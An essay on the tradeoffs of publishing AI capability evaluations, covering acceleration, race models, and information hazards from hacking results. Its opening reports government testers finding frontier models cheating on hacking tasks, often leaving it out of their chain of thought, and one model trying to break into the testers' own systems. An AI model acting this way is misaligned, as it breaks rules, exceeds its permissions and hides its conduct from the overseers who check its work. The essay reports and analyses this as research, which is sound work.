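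The British government's testers at AISI found cheating in every model they examined. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), they used another AI model to read the records of hacking tests and flag any step that broke the rules or went outside the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates over 475 runs per model, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher because the monitoring model can miss cases. When AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

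AISI's finding about the models' reasoning matters more for Christiano's argument than the rates do. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought, the readable reasoning they produce as they work. Sometimes a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. Being able to read an agent's steps still helps, but it protects people much less than Christiano hoped.

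Some evidence supports Christiano's view. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter a lot, so developers may be able to train agents that cheat less. METR was also somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model's chain of thought to look good, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. Still, the agents that companies sell in 2026 are not the ones Christiano thought it might be good to accelerate.

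His premise about understanding doesn't depend on any of this. Someone who thinks faster progress in agents is plainly bad can still believe that the public should know what agents can do, as long as the knowledge is worth the speed. Cheating strengthens the case for publishing, because a hospital or bank deciding whether to leave an agent unattended needs to know that it may break the rules. But it also weakens the case, because METR's report could only place the horizon between 11 hours and more than 270, which is little help to anyone planning for next year.

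### Does later progress still repay the speed?

Christiano's estimate that half a day would be regained later assumed that companies were neglecting agents. That was plausible in 2023, but Sequoia called 2026 the year of the long-running agent and listed businesses already selling agents for medicine, law, cybersecurity and recruitment. By Christiano's reasoning, less time is regained in a well-funded area, and more time may even be lost. Nobody has measured the effect, but half a day now looks too high.

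A further problem is that speeding up AI development now may speed it up again later, if better agents help to build still better ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company delegates a growing share of its development work to AI systems, and this speeds the work up. Christiano said he hadn't seen anyone properly lay out the argument that progress builds momentum, and that the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite.

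In a July note on a paper they wrote with seven other economists, two researchers at METR (2026) explain that shortages of data, computing power or experiments could end an acceleration in AI progress. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This doesn't show that gains made now compound, but it's a good reason not to assume that slower progress later will offset faster progress now.

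The value of a later day has changed too. Christiano was comparing 2023 with a time when AI systems would be very powerful, and that time may already have begun. If a day in 2026 is worth as much as any later day, the multiplier falls from 2 to 1, and even his highest estimate, that 0.9 days are regained later for each day of acceleration, leaves a small loss. A multiplier of 1 may be too pessimistic, because he expected the value of time for policy to double several more times. But anyone deciding what to publish now would be safer assuming that each day of acceleration loses a full day. The total loss then depends on how many days of acceleration publication causes.

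### What rivals learn

Publishing results could speed up AI development a lot by showing rivals which lines of research work. A company might have four ideas for improving its agents, only one of which is any good, and need three months to try each. If it tries them in a random order, it will take seven and a half months on average to find the good one. If a competitor's published results make clear which idea succeeded, the company needs only three months, a saving of four and a half, even without access to the competitor's code. Critics of plans to make AI companies publish their internal measurements worry that the figures would help rivals in this way and also help them raise money.

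Evaluators also take the danger of publishing seriously. In *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, the founding document of its risk committee, METR (then called ARC Evals) accepted that publishing its methods in full could make harmful capabilities easier to develop. Good elicitation methods are a particular problem, because techniques that get the best performance out of a model in a test will often do the same in a product. For example, after OpenAI explained which two settings had tripled its model's score on a set of puzzle games, any competitor could try them.

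Others think that rivals are already moving as fast as they can and will find out what they need anyway. This is more plausible for simple ideas, such as asking a model to reason before it answers, than for an expensive training method that took a year to get right. The four and a half months in the example also come from learning which idea worked. A competitor learns much less from a score alone, because a larger model, better data or any of the four ideas could have produced it. So the objection that publishing speeds up AI development is strong for explanations of why an agent improved, but fairly weak for reports of how well it did. Economists have used formal models of races to study the separate question of whether rivals would respond to a score by cutting corners on safety.

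### What investors learn

Christiano claims that outsiders learn the most from published results, but those outsiders include investors. The venture capital firm Sequoia, for example, cited METR's measurements as evidence when it called the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026) is an essay by someone who had contributed a task to METR's tests and had become less proud of it. It argues that venture capitalists tend to follow one another, so METR's best-known graph, which shows time horizons growing exponentially, has probably brought more money into AI. It also argues that companies and investors currently get more use out of the graph than the public does.

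The essay also compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular pace. Carver Mead, who coined the name, said in 1992 that the law was really about human activity and what people are allowed to believe. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies feared falling behind and invested enough to keep up with it. AI companies could come to treat METR's curve the same way.

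There is little evidence that this has happened. A longer version of the essay, *Measuring is not enough anymore*, quotes a November 2025 social media post in which an OpenAI employee said that global stock markets depended on the graph, but the post may have been partly a joke. *How to game the METR plot* also says that the graph has influenced significant investments, but presents this as a suspicion, without first-hand knowledge of boardroom discussions. Sequoia's article shows that investors cite the graph, but not that they would have spent less without it.

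METR's own figures allow a rough test of whether its graph sped up AI development. Soon after METR published the graph in March 2025, Kwa estimated that time horizons had been doubling every three to four months since 2024. METR (2026) reported in January that they had grown about sixfold in the nine months after publication, which works out at a doubling every three and a half months. If the graph had attracted enough money to change the pace of AI, one might expect time horizons to have started doubling faster, but they didn't visibly do so. The test is weak, because the estimates rest on few models, new money takes time to have an effect, and progress might have slowed without the graph. But it provides no evidence of a large effect.

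A METR researcher, speaking personally, similarly argued that if the graph mainly served to attract investment, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, and their plans would set targets for the next time horizon. The researcher thought the public had more to learn than developers, who already believed AI might soon improve itself. An employee of one developer added that ordinary customers don't know or care about benchmark results when they choose a model.

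At today's level of spending, a published result would have to attract an enormous amount of money to speed up AI development much. Suppose a published graph led investors to put 1% more into AI for a year. If progress rose in proportion, the year would bring just under four extra days of progress, or fewer if chips or skilled people were in short supply. Even if slower progress later offset none of this, the graph would be worth publishing if it gave the public the equivalent of four more days to prepare. A 10% increase in investment would bring more than a month of extra progress, and a graph that mostly confirmed what regulators already knew would be unlikely to improve preparation enough to make up for that.

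### What everyone else learns

Good evidence of the benefits is also scarce. METR's researchers use the graph when they talk to policymakers and help companies write safety policies. *Measuring is not enough anymore* concedes that governments seem well informed by such evidence, but doubts that they always draw the right conclusions. Researchers also use figures that companies publish about themselves. The two economists at METR, who want to forecast whether AI will speed up its own development, say that several companies released useful data on this in the first half of 2026, and their paper lists further facts they would like to have. None of these examples shows a published result changing a government's or company's decision.

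Published figures can also mislead. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors complained in a METR publication that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Some readers think a time horizon is how long an AI can work on its own, when it refers to the amount of human labour a task would require. A minister who made this mistake might prepare for the wrong thing. But withholding the figures wouldn't help, because the minister would then have to rely on rumours and the companies' advertising.

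If a published test leads a government to begin preparing for AI-run cyberattacks six months earlier, the benefit easily outweighs a few days of faster development, but if officials read the result and do nothing, even one day of acceleration is too much. Soares's complaint in 2023 that nobody had a workable plan for responding to bad news is therefore a stronger objection to Christiano's argument than any objection about investment. Governments could answer it by deciding in advance what they will do if a test shows a particular capability.

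## Does knowing what rivals can do make a race more dangerous?

A published result can do harm even if it teaches rivals nothing about how to build better AI. A company that learns that a competitor is close behind may skip safety work to stay in front. Christiano's estimates of days gained and lost don't cover this danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. To their surprise, disaster was least likely in the model when the competing teams knew nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own.

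### A race with one winner

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a fixed, randomly assigned capability, then chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ |
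| µ | The highest possible capability; the larger it is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking |
| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| c − s | A team's score |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If w stands for the safety level of whichever rival wins, a team's expected payoff is:

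(chance of winning × s) + (chance of losing × (1 − e) × w)

Cutting safety raises the chance of winning but makes winning worth less. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in three cases. At the equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

If the teams know nothing, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by ε × es/µ. The cut also lowers the payoff by ε/n, because the team already had a 1/n chance of winning and its AI would now be less safe by ε. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose total safety (s = 1).

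If each team knows only its own capability, the same comparison gives s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful because they expect to win, while weak teams take more risks.

If every team knows how capable all the teams are, only the capability gap between the top two, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth roughly s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team does better by overtaking if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is large enough.

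### A narrow lead and a wide one

Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1. The leader has a capability of 1.5, and its rival has either 1.4 or 0.7. The table gives the chance of disaster.

| What the teams know | Rival at 1.4 | Rival at 0.7 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 90% | 20% | 42% |

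A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.75 whoever its rival is. Once both capabilities are public, its choice depends on the rival's strength. With enmity at 1, a rival gets nothing from losing, so it will give up all its precautions. The stronger rival then scores 1.4, and the leader can match that only by cutting its safety level to 0.1. The weaker rival can score 0.7 at most, so against it the leader can keep a safety level of 0.8.

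With these numbers, revealing the capabilities makes the race safer in exactly half of all possible pairings, those in which the weaker team has less than half the leader's capability. The average risk still rises, because a leader already far enough ahead to choose total safety can't become any safer with a wider lead. Armstrong and colleagues give a more general reason. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner must be weak, which can happen only if all the other teams are weak too. When all capabilities are public, strong teams can also be reckless if two of them happen to be close.

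The ranking depends on µ and e, however. If both are 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know nothing about capability, 78% when they know only their own and 67% when they also know their rivals'. Capability matters so little here that most teams would take risks if they had to guess their rivals' capability, but some leaders take less risk when they see that they are ahead.

In both examples, the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that position, since no one knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is no longer possible because companies now test their own models in detail. Publishing results therefore moves them from knowing their own capability towards knowing everyone's, which can be good or bad in the model.

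### Adding luck

In real research, the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this to the model. They consider two states racing for a dangerous military technology. If k is a state's score, the probability that state 1 wins is:

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The new quantity, m, is the race's decisiveness. A state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one.

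Whether making capabilities public makes a race more dangerous depends on how much luck affects the outcome. In the paper's main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m is above about 6. Below that, it is safer, because luck decides more of the race and cutting corners gains a state little. Two states that know they are close then quickly become much more careful. A weak state that knows only its own capability responds less and still has reason to gamble.

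Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in a new field and high when a technology improves on an existing one and progress is predictable. In 2023 they warned against hype about rapid progress, noting that experts thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has since improved along fairly steady trends, such as the growth in METR's time horizons, which suggests a higher m and a stronger case for secrecy. But several companies' models remain close in capability, and a small lead hasn't let any company win outright. Nobody has measured m for AI, so the threshold of 6 can't be used to decide whether to publish a particular result.

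In another version of the model, the loser's precautions also affected the risk, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests. The risk rose whatever the states knew, because each state got less of the benefit of its own caution. This version is closer to the AI industry, where a company in third place can also cause an accident.

### Do real competitors behave like this?

The historical evidence is mixed. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States began building missiles quickly, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented the race. Yet the United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead, and had more than 1,000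 missiles by 1965.

The Sputnik satellite, launched in 1957, is their example of public information making a close race worse. It revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to drift. The model's creators picked these cases, so they illustrate the model but don't test it. The missile case suggests one use for independent results. If a company exaggerates what its AI can do, a published test could keep its rivals from panicking.

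In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs, choosing in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. People were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to play unsafe when they were behind, though this result depended on how the analysis was set up. Both findings came from exploratory analysis, after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. No version of the experiment hid players' moves from each other, so it supports the idea that players who are behind take risks but doesn't show that secrecy would stop them.

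### What the models leave out

Both models have a single prize. But AI companies sell competing products at the same time, and one that comes second can still make a great deal of money, so it has less reason to risk everything on one release. The single-prize assumption would fit better if companies believed that the first very powerful AI would let its owner dominate the rest, as some people in the industry do.

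The racing models also assume that rivals learn something new from publication about how likely each team is to win. Rivals usually learn little from a score for a released AI system, because they can pay to use it and test it themselves. They learn much more from results for an unreleased system. So the danger from racing is a reason to be careful with results for unreleased systems, but a poor reason to keep results for released ones from the public.

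Neither model includes a regulator. If a government required both teams to keep a safety level of at least 0.7 in the example with the narrow lead, the rival could score no more than 0.7, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.8, and the risk would fall from 90% to 20%. To enforce such a rule, the government needs to know what the systems can do, but it can learn this in confidence. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that regulating resources or helping firms make binding commitments can reduce the harm in some kinds of market but not all.

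Public reaction is also missing, and this omission matters most when results are published to the world. Voters may demand safety rules, and customers may avoid a company that takes too many risks, but only if they know what is happening. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Publication can also lead people to demand that their own country catch up, so the reaction won't always favour caution. But if companies share results only with each other, any added danger from knowing how close the race is remains, without public pressure to slow down.

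### Agreements need verified knowledge

The most important omission is any way for teams to make a deal. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. A company that stops alone gains little. The legal site Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is".

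Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that secrecy may calm a race but also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine this problem formally in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop for good, and further progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain. But faster news can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

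Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading AI gets ahead of it. The firms can agree to keep pace with safety research, each threatening to race if the other does. The delay between developing a model internally and releasing it weakens this agreement because it lets a firm hide its progress. If safety research advances at half the firms' full speed, a firm that races secretly for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. If the delay is one month, the lead is about two weeks of full-speed work.

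The delay matters only when the risk is moderate, in which case an agreement survives only if the delay is short. If firms think disaster is unlikely, they race even if they can see everything, and if they think it likely enough, they hold back however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay by revealing what unreleased models can do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a similar lesson from their earlier paper. He argued in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that any slowdown would require ways for companies to share information.

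Some deals also depend on knowing the size of a lead. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap is the right size, so neither side can tell whether a bargain is possible if both are guessing about the gap.

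These models assume that evaluations reveal true capability, which is optimistic. A firm that wants to hide a lead can test its AI model badly and report a low score. Even honest measurements may be too imprecise. If a pact had limited AI models to a time horizon of 20 hours, METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't have shown whether the model complied, because the estimates fell on both sides of the limit. An inspector would need to check how the company tested its model and what it was training next. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with access to their code, internal messages and records of computer use.

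An arrangement like this informs governments but not the public. It may also be easier than having companies tell each other directly, because the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter them from cooperating even when it would be useful (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). But inspectors can verify only what happens in the places they are allowed to enter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. A detailed public report on the leaders would reach all of these projects, including those that had promised nothing in return.

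## How much do published findings help attackers, and for how long?

A capability result can reach criminals and hostile governments as well as rival companies. Many of them don't need to build AI because they can rent or download someone else's model. How much they gain from a finding depends on what they learn from it and whether they would soon have learned it anyway. The net harm also depends on how defenders use the same finding.

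### Three kinds of help

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A capability result can create this risk by showing that something is possible, which system can do it, or how to do it.

If the university team in the office-network example publishes only that an AI agent broke into some of the team's test networks, an attacker learns that the idea is worth trying. If the team also ranks ten models by success rate, he learns which one to use and does less testing. If it releases its prompt, scaffold and transcripts, he can skip most of the work.

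Publicizing information that people could already find can still help attackers by drawing their attention to what is possible. Bostrom calls this danger an attention hazard. The science of biological weapons was already public, but Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his group had become aware of the weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

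Published findings that an AI model can hack probably help attackers less than they once did, because AI companies now advertise this ability themselves. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, came third among the models it had tested at developing exploits. It also claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). An outside evaluator who confirms that such a model can hack tells attackers little new. Developers don't usually advertise that their models can help with biological weapons, so a public warning about that is more likely to give somebody the idea.

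Revealing which system is best for hacking is riskier if it is an open-weight model. In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which identified Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time of testing. AISI also reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, and that a long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with comparable closed models. A criminal could use these findings to choose a model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban him, but nobody can do that once he has downloaded an open-weight model. On the other hand, AISI was warning companies that they had only months to prepare, and the warning would have been hard to act on if AISI hadn't said how capable these models were.

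### When disclosure favours defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares what attackers and defenders gain from the same publication. Attackers gain little if they could have discovered the information themselves, or if they lack the skill to use it. They gain most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

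Which attackers a publication helps depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific idea mostly helps skilled attackers, who can do the rest themselves, while finished code helps people who couldn't have written it. So a team that publishes its success rates but withholds its scaffold (the software built around the model) still gives a capable intelligence agency some help, but gives an unskilled attacker very little.

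Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the danger and have a practical way to address it. Software flaws often meet both conditions. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003, locksmiths were furious with a researcher for revealing that someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

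Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often more like the locks, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. In one early case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update will change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They base this conclusion on argument rather than measurement, and they deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science.

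A result about a hacking agent falls somewhere between a result about a software flaw and one about a faked voice. The agent attacks software, which people can patch, but they can't learn what to patch from its success rate. A small firm that learns that agents can break into 65% of networks like its own should update its software faster, retire old machines and watch for intruders. That takes money and at least several months. If the tests also reveal particular flaws, the evaluator can report them privately to the software's makers and wait for a patch before publishing them.

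Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every evaluator released its best scaffold because another evaluator was about to, attackers would have all of them. The same objection partly applies to Christiano's observation that people tend to come up with the same ideas anyway, but his observation still holds for ideas that attackers would come up with on their own.

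### What happened when people disclosed software flaws

Researchers have studied software flaws long enough to measure some of these effects. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Attackers also work faster. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that had been attacked before they were disclosed. Secrecy had left victims exposed to these attacks for 312 days on average. But after disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times, because criminals who hadn't known about the flaw could now use it.

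A patch helps only the people who install it. Antonio Nappa and colleagues tracked 1,593 flaws in common programs across 8.4 million computers for *The Attack of the Clones* (2015). By the time an exploit appeared, a median of at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch, so most users were still unprotected even though the vendor had released a fix.

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011) comes closest to estimating the overall effect. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. They found that attacks began sooner when someone disclosed a flaw immediately instead of first giving the vendor time to fix it. The attacks also reached slightly more of the possible targets, but their total volume was slightly lower. Disclosure timing was not random, so the two groups of flaws may have differed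 in other ways. Still, the study offers little evidence that immediate disclosure does either great harm or great good.

AI has since made it more dangerous to update software slowly. A published patch contains clues about the flaw it repairs, but turning those clues into an attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model can often do this without help. In October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could do it for browser fixes that users had not yet received (*Open-weight models*). Repeating the older studies today would probably show a much shorter gap between disclosure and attack.

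### The bird-flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish a dangerous result without its method involved H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health helped fund both.

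Fouchier described his main result at a conference in September 2011, before a journal had published it. By the time the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the two manuscripts, other scientists already knew that such a virus was possible. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but remove the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the details would receive them privately. The board could only advise, but *Science* and *Nature* delayed publishing the papers while the debate continued.

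The board changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revisions made the viruses look less dangerous than members had feared. For example, the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. Members had also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. Meanwhile, the government had failed to find a practical way to send the missing details only to people who needed them.

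*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods included. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to the journal.

The board's first recommendation might have worked better if a private channel had existed before anyone needed it. Setting one up would have meant deciding which laboratories qualified, who would check them and what would happen if a copy leaked. Those questions would have been easier to settle when NIH awarded the grants than when two famous journals were waiting to publish. AI evaluators who plan to give some readers more detail than others would also find them easier to settle early.

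No one is known to have misused the papers. This isn't strong evidence that publication was safe, because few people have the skill and equipment to repeat the work, and most of them have had no wish to cause harm.

### What became of the research policy

The US government issued its first policy on such research in March 2012, as the board was meeting to reconsider. The policy required federal agencies to check the work they funded for seven kinds of risky experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins. If an experiment worried an agency, it could ask the researchers to redact the paper or, in serious cases, it could classify the work. Another policy in 2014 gave universities duties, and guidance in 2017 covered research that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

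A 2024 policy combined these arrangements but never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The office missed the deadline, which disappointed critics of the research whom Reason (2025) interviewed that September. The administration released a replacement on 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026), nearly 11 months late.

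The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread, and that could seriously harm society. The possible harms include information hazards. An independent board will review proposals that might meet the definition and must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information.

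The policy is much weaker on what happens after an experiment. Researchers must describe their precautions to a journal if it asks. Journals "should consider" setting up their own reviews. Universities must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy gives them no procedure for deciding which information does. A dispute like the one in 2011 would probably end up with journal editors again, unless the funding ban had stopped the experiment first.

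Most AI work falls outside the ban. The policy prohibits purely computational research, including the use of software to design a new biological agent, only if the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. The policy does apply when a laboratory proposes to make a dangerous agent that a computer designed. The White House science office will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that this stops short of banning the use of AI in hazardous projects.

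A federally funded team could therefore test whether a chatbot helps novices plan a dangerous experiment, and the policy wouldn't stop it from publishing the score. If the team worked at a university with federal biology funding, the general duty to avoid compromising national security might discourage it from releasing the transcripts. The policy doesn't cover tests of hacking.

### The Illinois study in hindsight

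In 2024 Fang and his colleagues published GPT-4's success rates but not the prompt, which is roughly what the flu board had first recommended. Attackers learned that the idea worked and that GPT-4 was the only model tested that could do it. Two widely used open-source scanning programs also failed. Directing attackers to GPT-4 was less dangerous because OpenAI controlled access to the model and could look for abuse.

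The prompt was about 1,000 tokens (perhaps 800 words), and the rest of the agent was a short program built on a public framework. A skilled attacker could probably have written a substitute within a few days. Withholding the prompt would have made more difference to people with little skill, though in 2024 they might have struggled to run the agent even with the prompt.

Because the transcripts were kept secret, outsiders could not determine whether GPT-4 had copied its attacks from the web, as Chris Rohlf suspected. There is partial evidence against a different suspicion, that GPT-4 had memorised the attacks in training. Eleven of the flaws became public after its training data ended, and Fang and colleagues reported that it exploited nine of them. But a company deciding in April 2024 whether to spend money on faster patching had to trust the team about the rest.

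The study also found that GPT-4 depended heavily on the flaws' public descriptions, which are meant to help users understand why they should update. Without them, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in a third of cases but exploited only one flaw. The software industry can't simply stop publishing these descriptions, because defenders use them to decide which machines to update first.

Every open-weight model in the Illinois study failed, but that result is no longer reassuring. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, a much harder target than most of those in the study, and the model produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

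### How soon attackers catch up

If an evaluator keeps a new capability secret, the secrecy lasts only until attackers discover the capability themselves, which they can certainly do once an open-weight model has it. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough upper limit on how long secrecy can help.

AISI's July 2026 study found that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was about five months behind on the short tasks. It did worse in the simulated attack, where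 it got less far than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time.

In AISI's tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months, so it seems to have shortened since then. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not work hard to get their best performance. The simulated network also had no human defenders, so the results are a more reliable guide to how the models compare than to how they would do against a well-run company.

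Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag for general ability. In May 2026, it estimated that open models had been four months behind on average since January, using an index that combines many tests. For hacking alone, its October estimate was 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months for hacking. The hacking figures are the better guide for planning the release of a hacking result, since the general index would understate how long secrecy lasts.

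These figures can change quickly when a closed model makes a large advance. Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. The US testing centre CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that the newer open model Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint test by CAISI and AISI. But only four months after Mythos Preview appeared, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it in Anthropic's test on Chrome, with 50 successes to 56. That result makes a lag of a year or more look unlikely, although one benchmark can't show that the two models are equally dangerous.

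A finding may not stay secret for the whole lag between a closed model's release and an open model catching up, because attackers can rent the closed model or read its developer's advertising long before then. But evaluators often test a model before its release, which can add to the time a finding stays secret. If an evaluator finds something two months before release and the developer says nothing about it, the secret could last 6 to 9 months. Secrecy about a laboratory method may last longer still, because downloading a model does not give attackers the equipment or practical skill.

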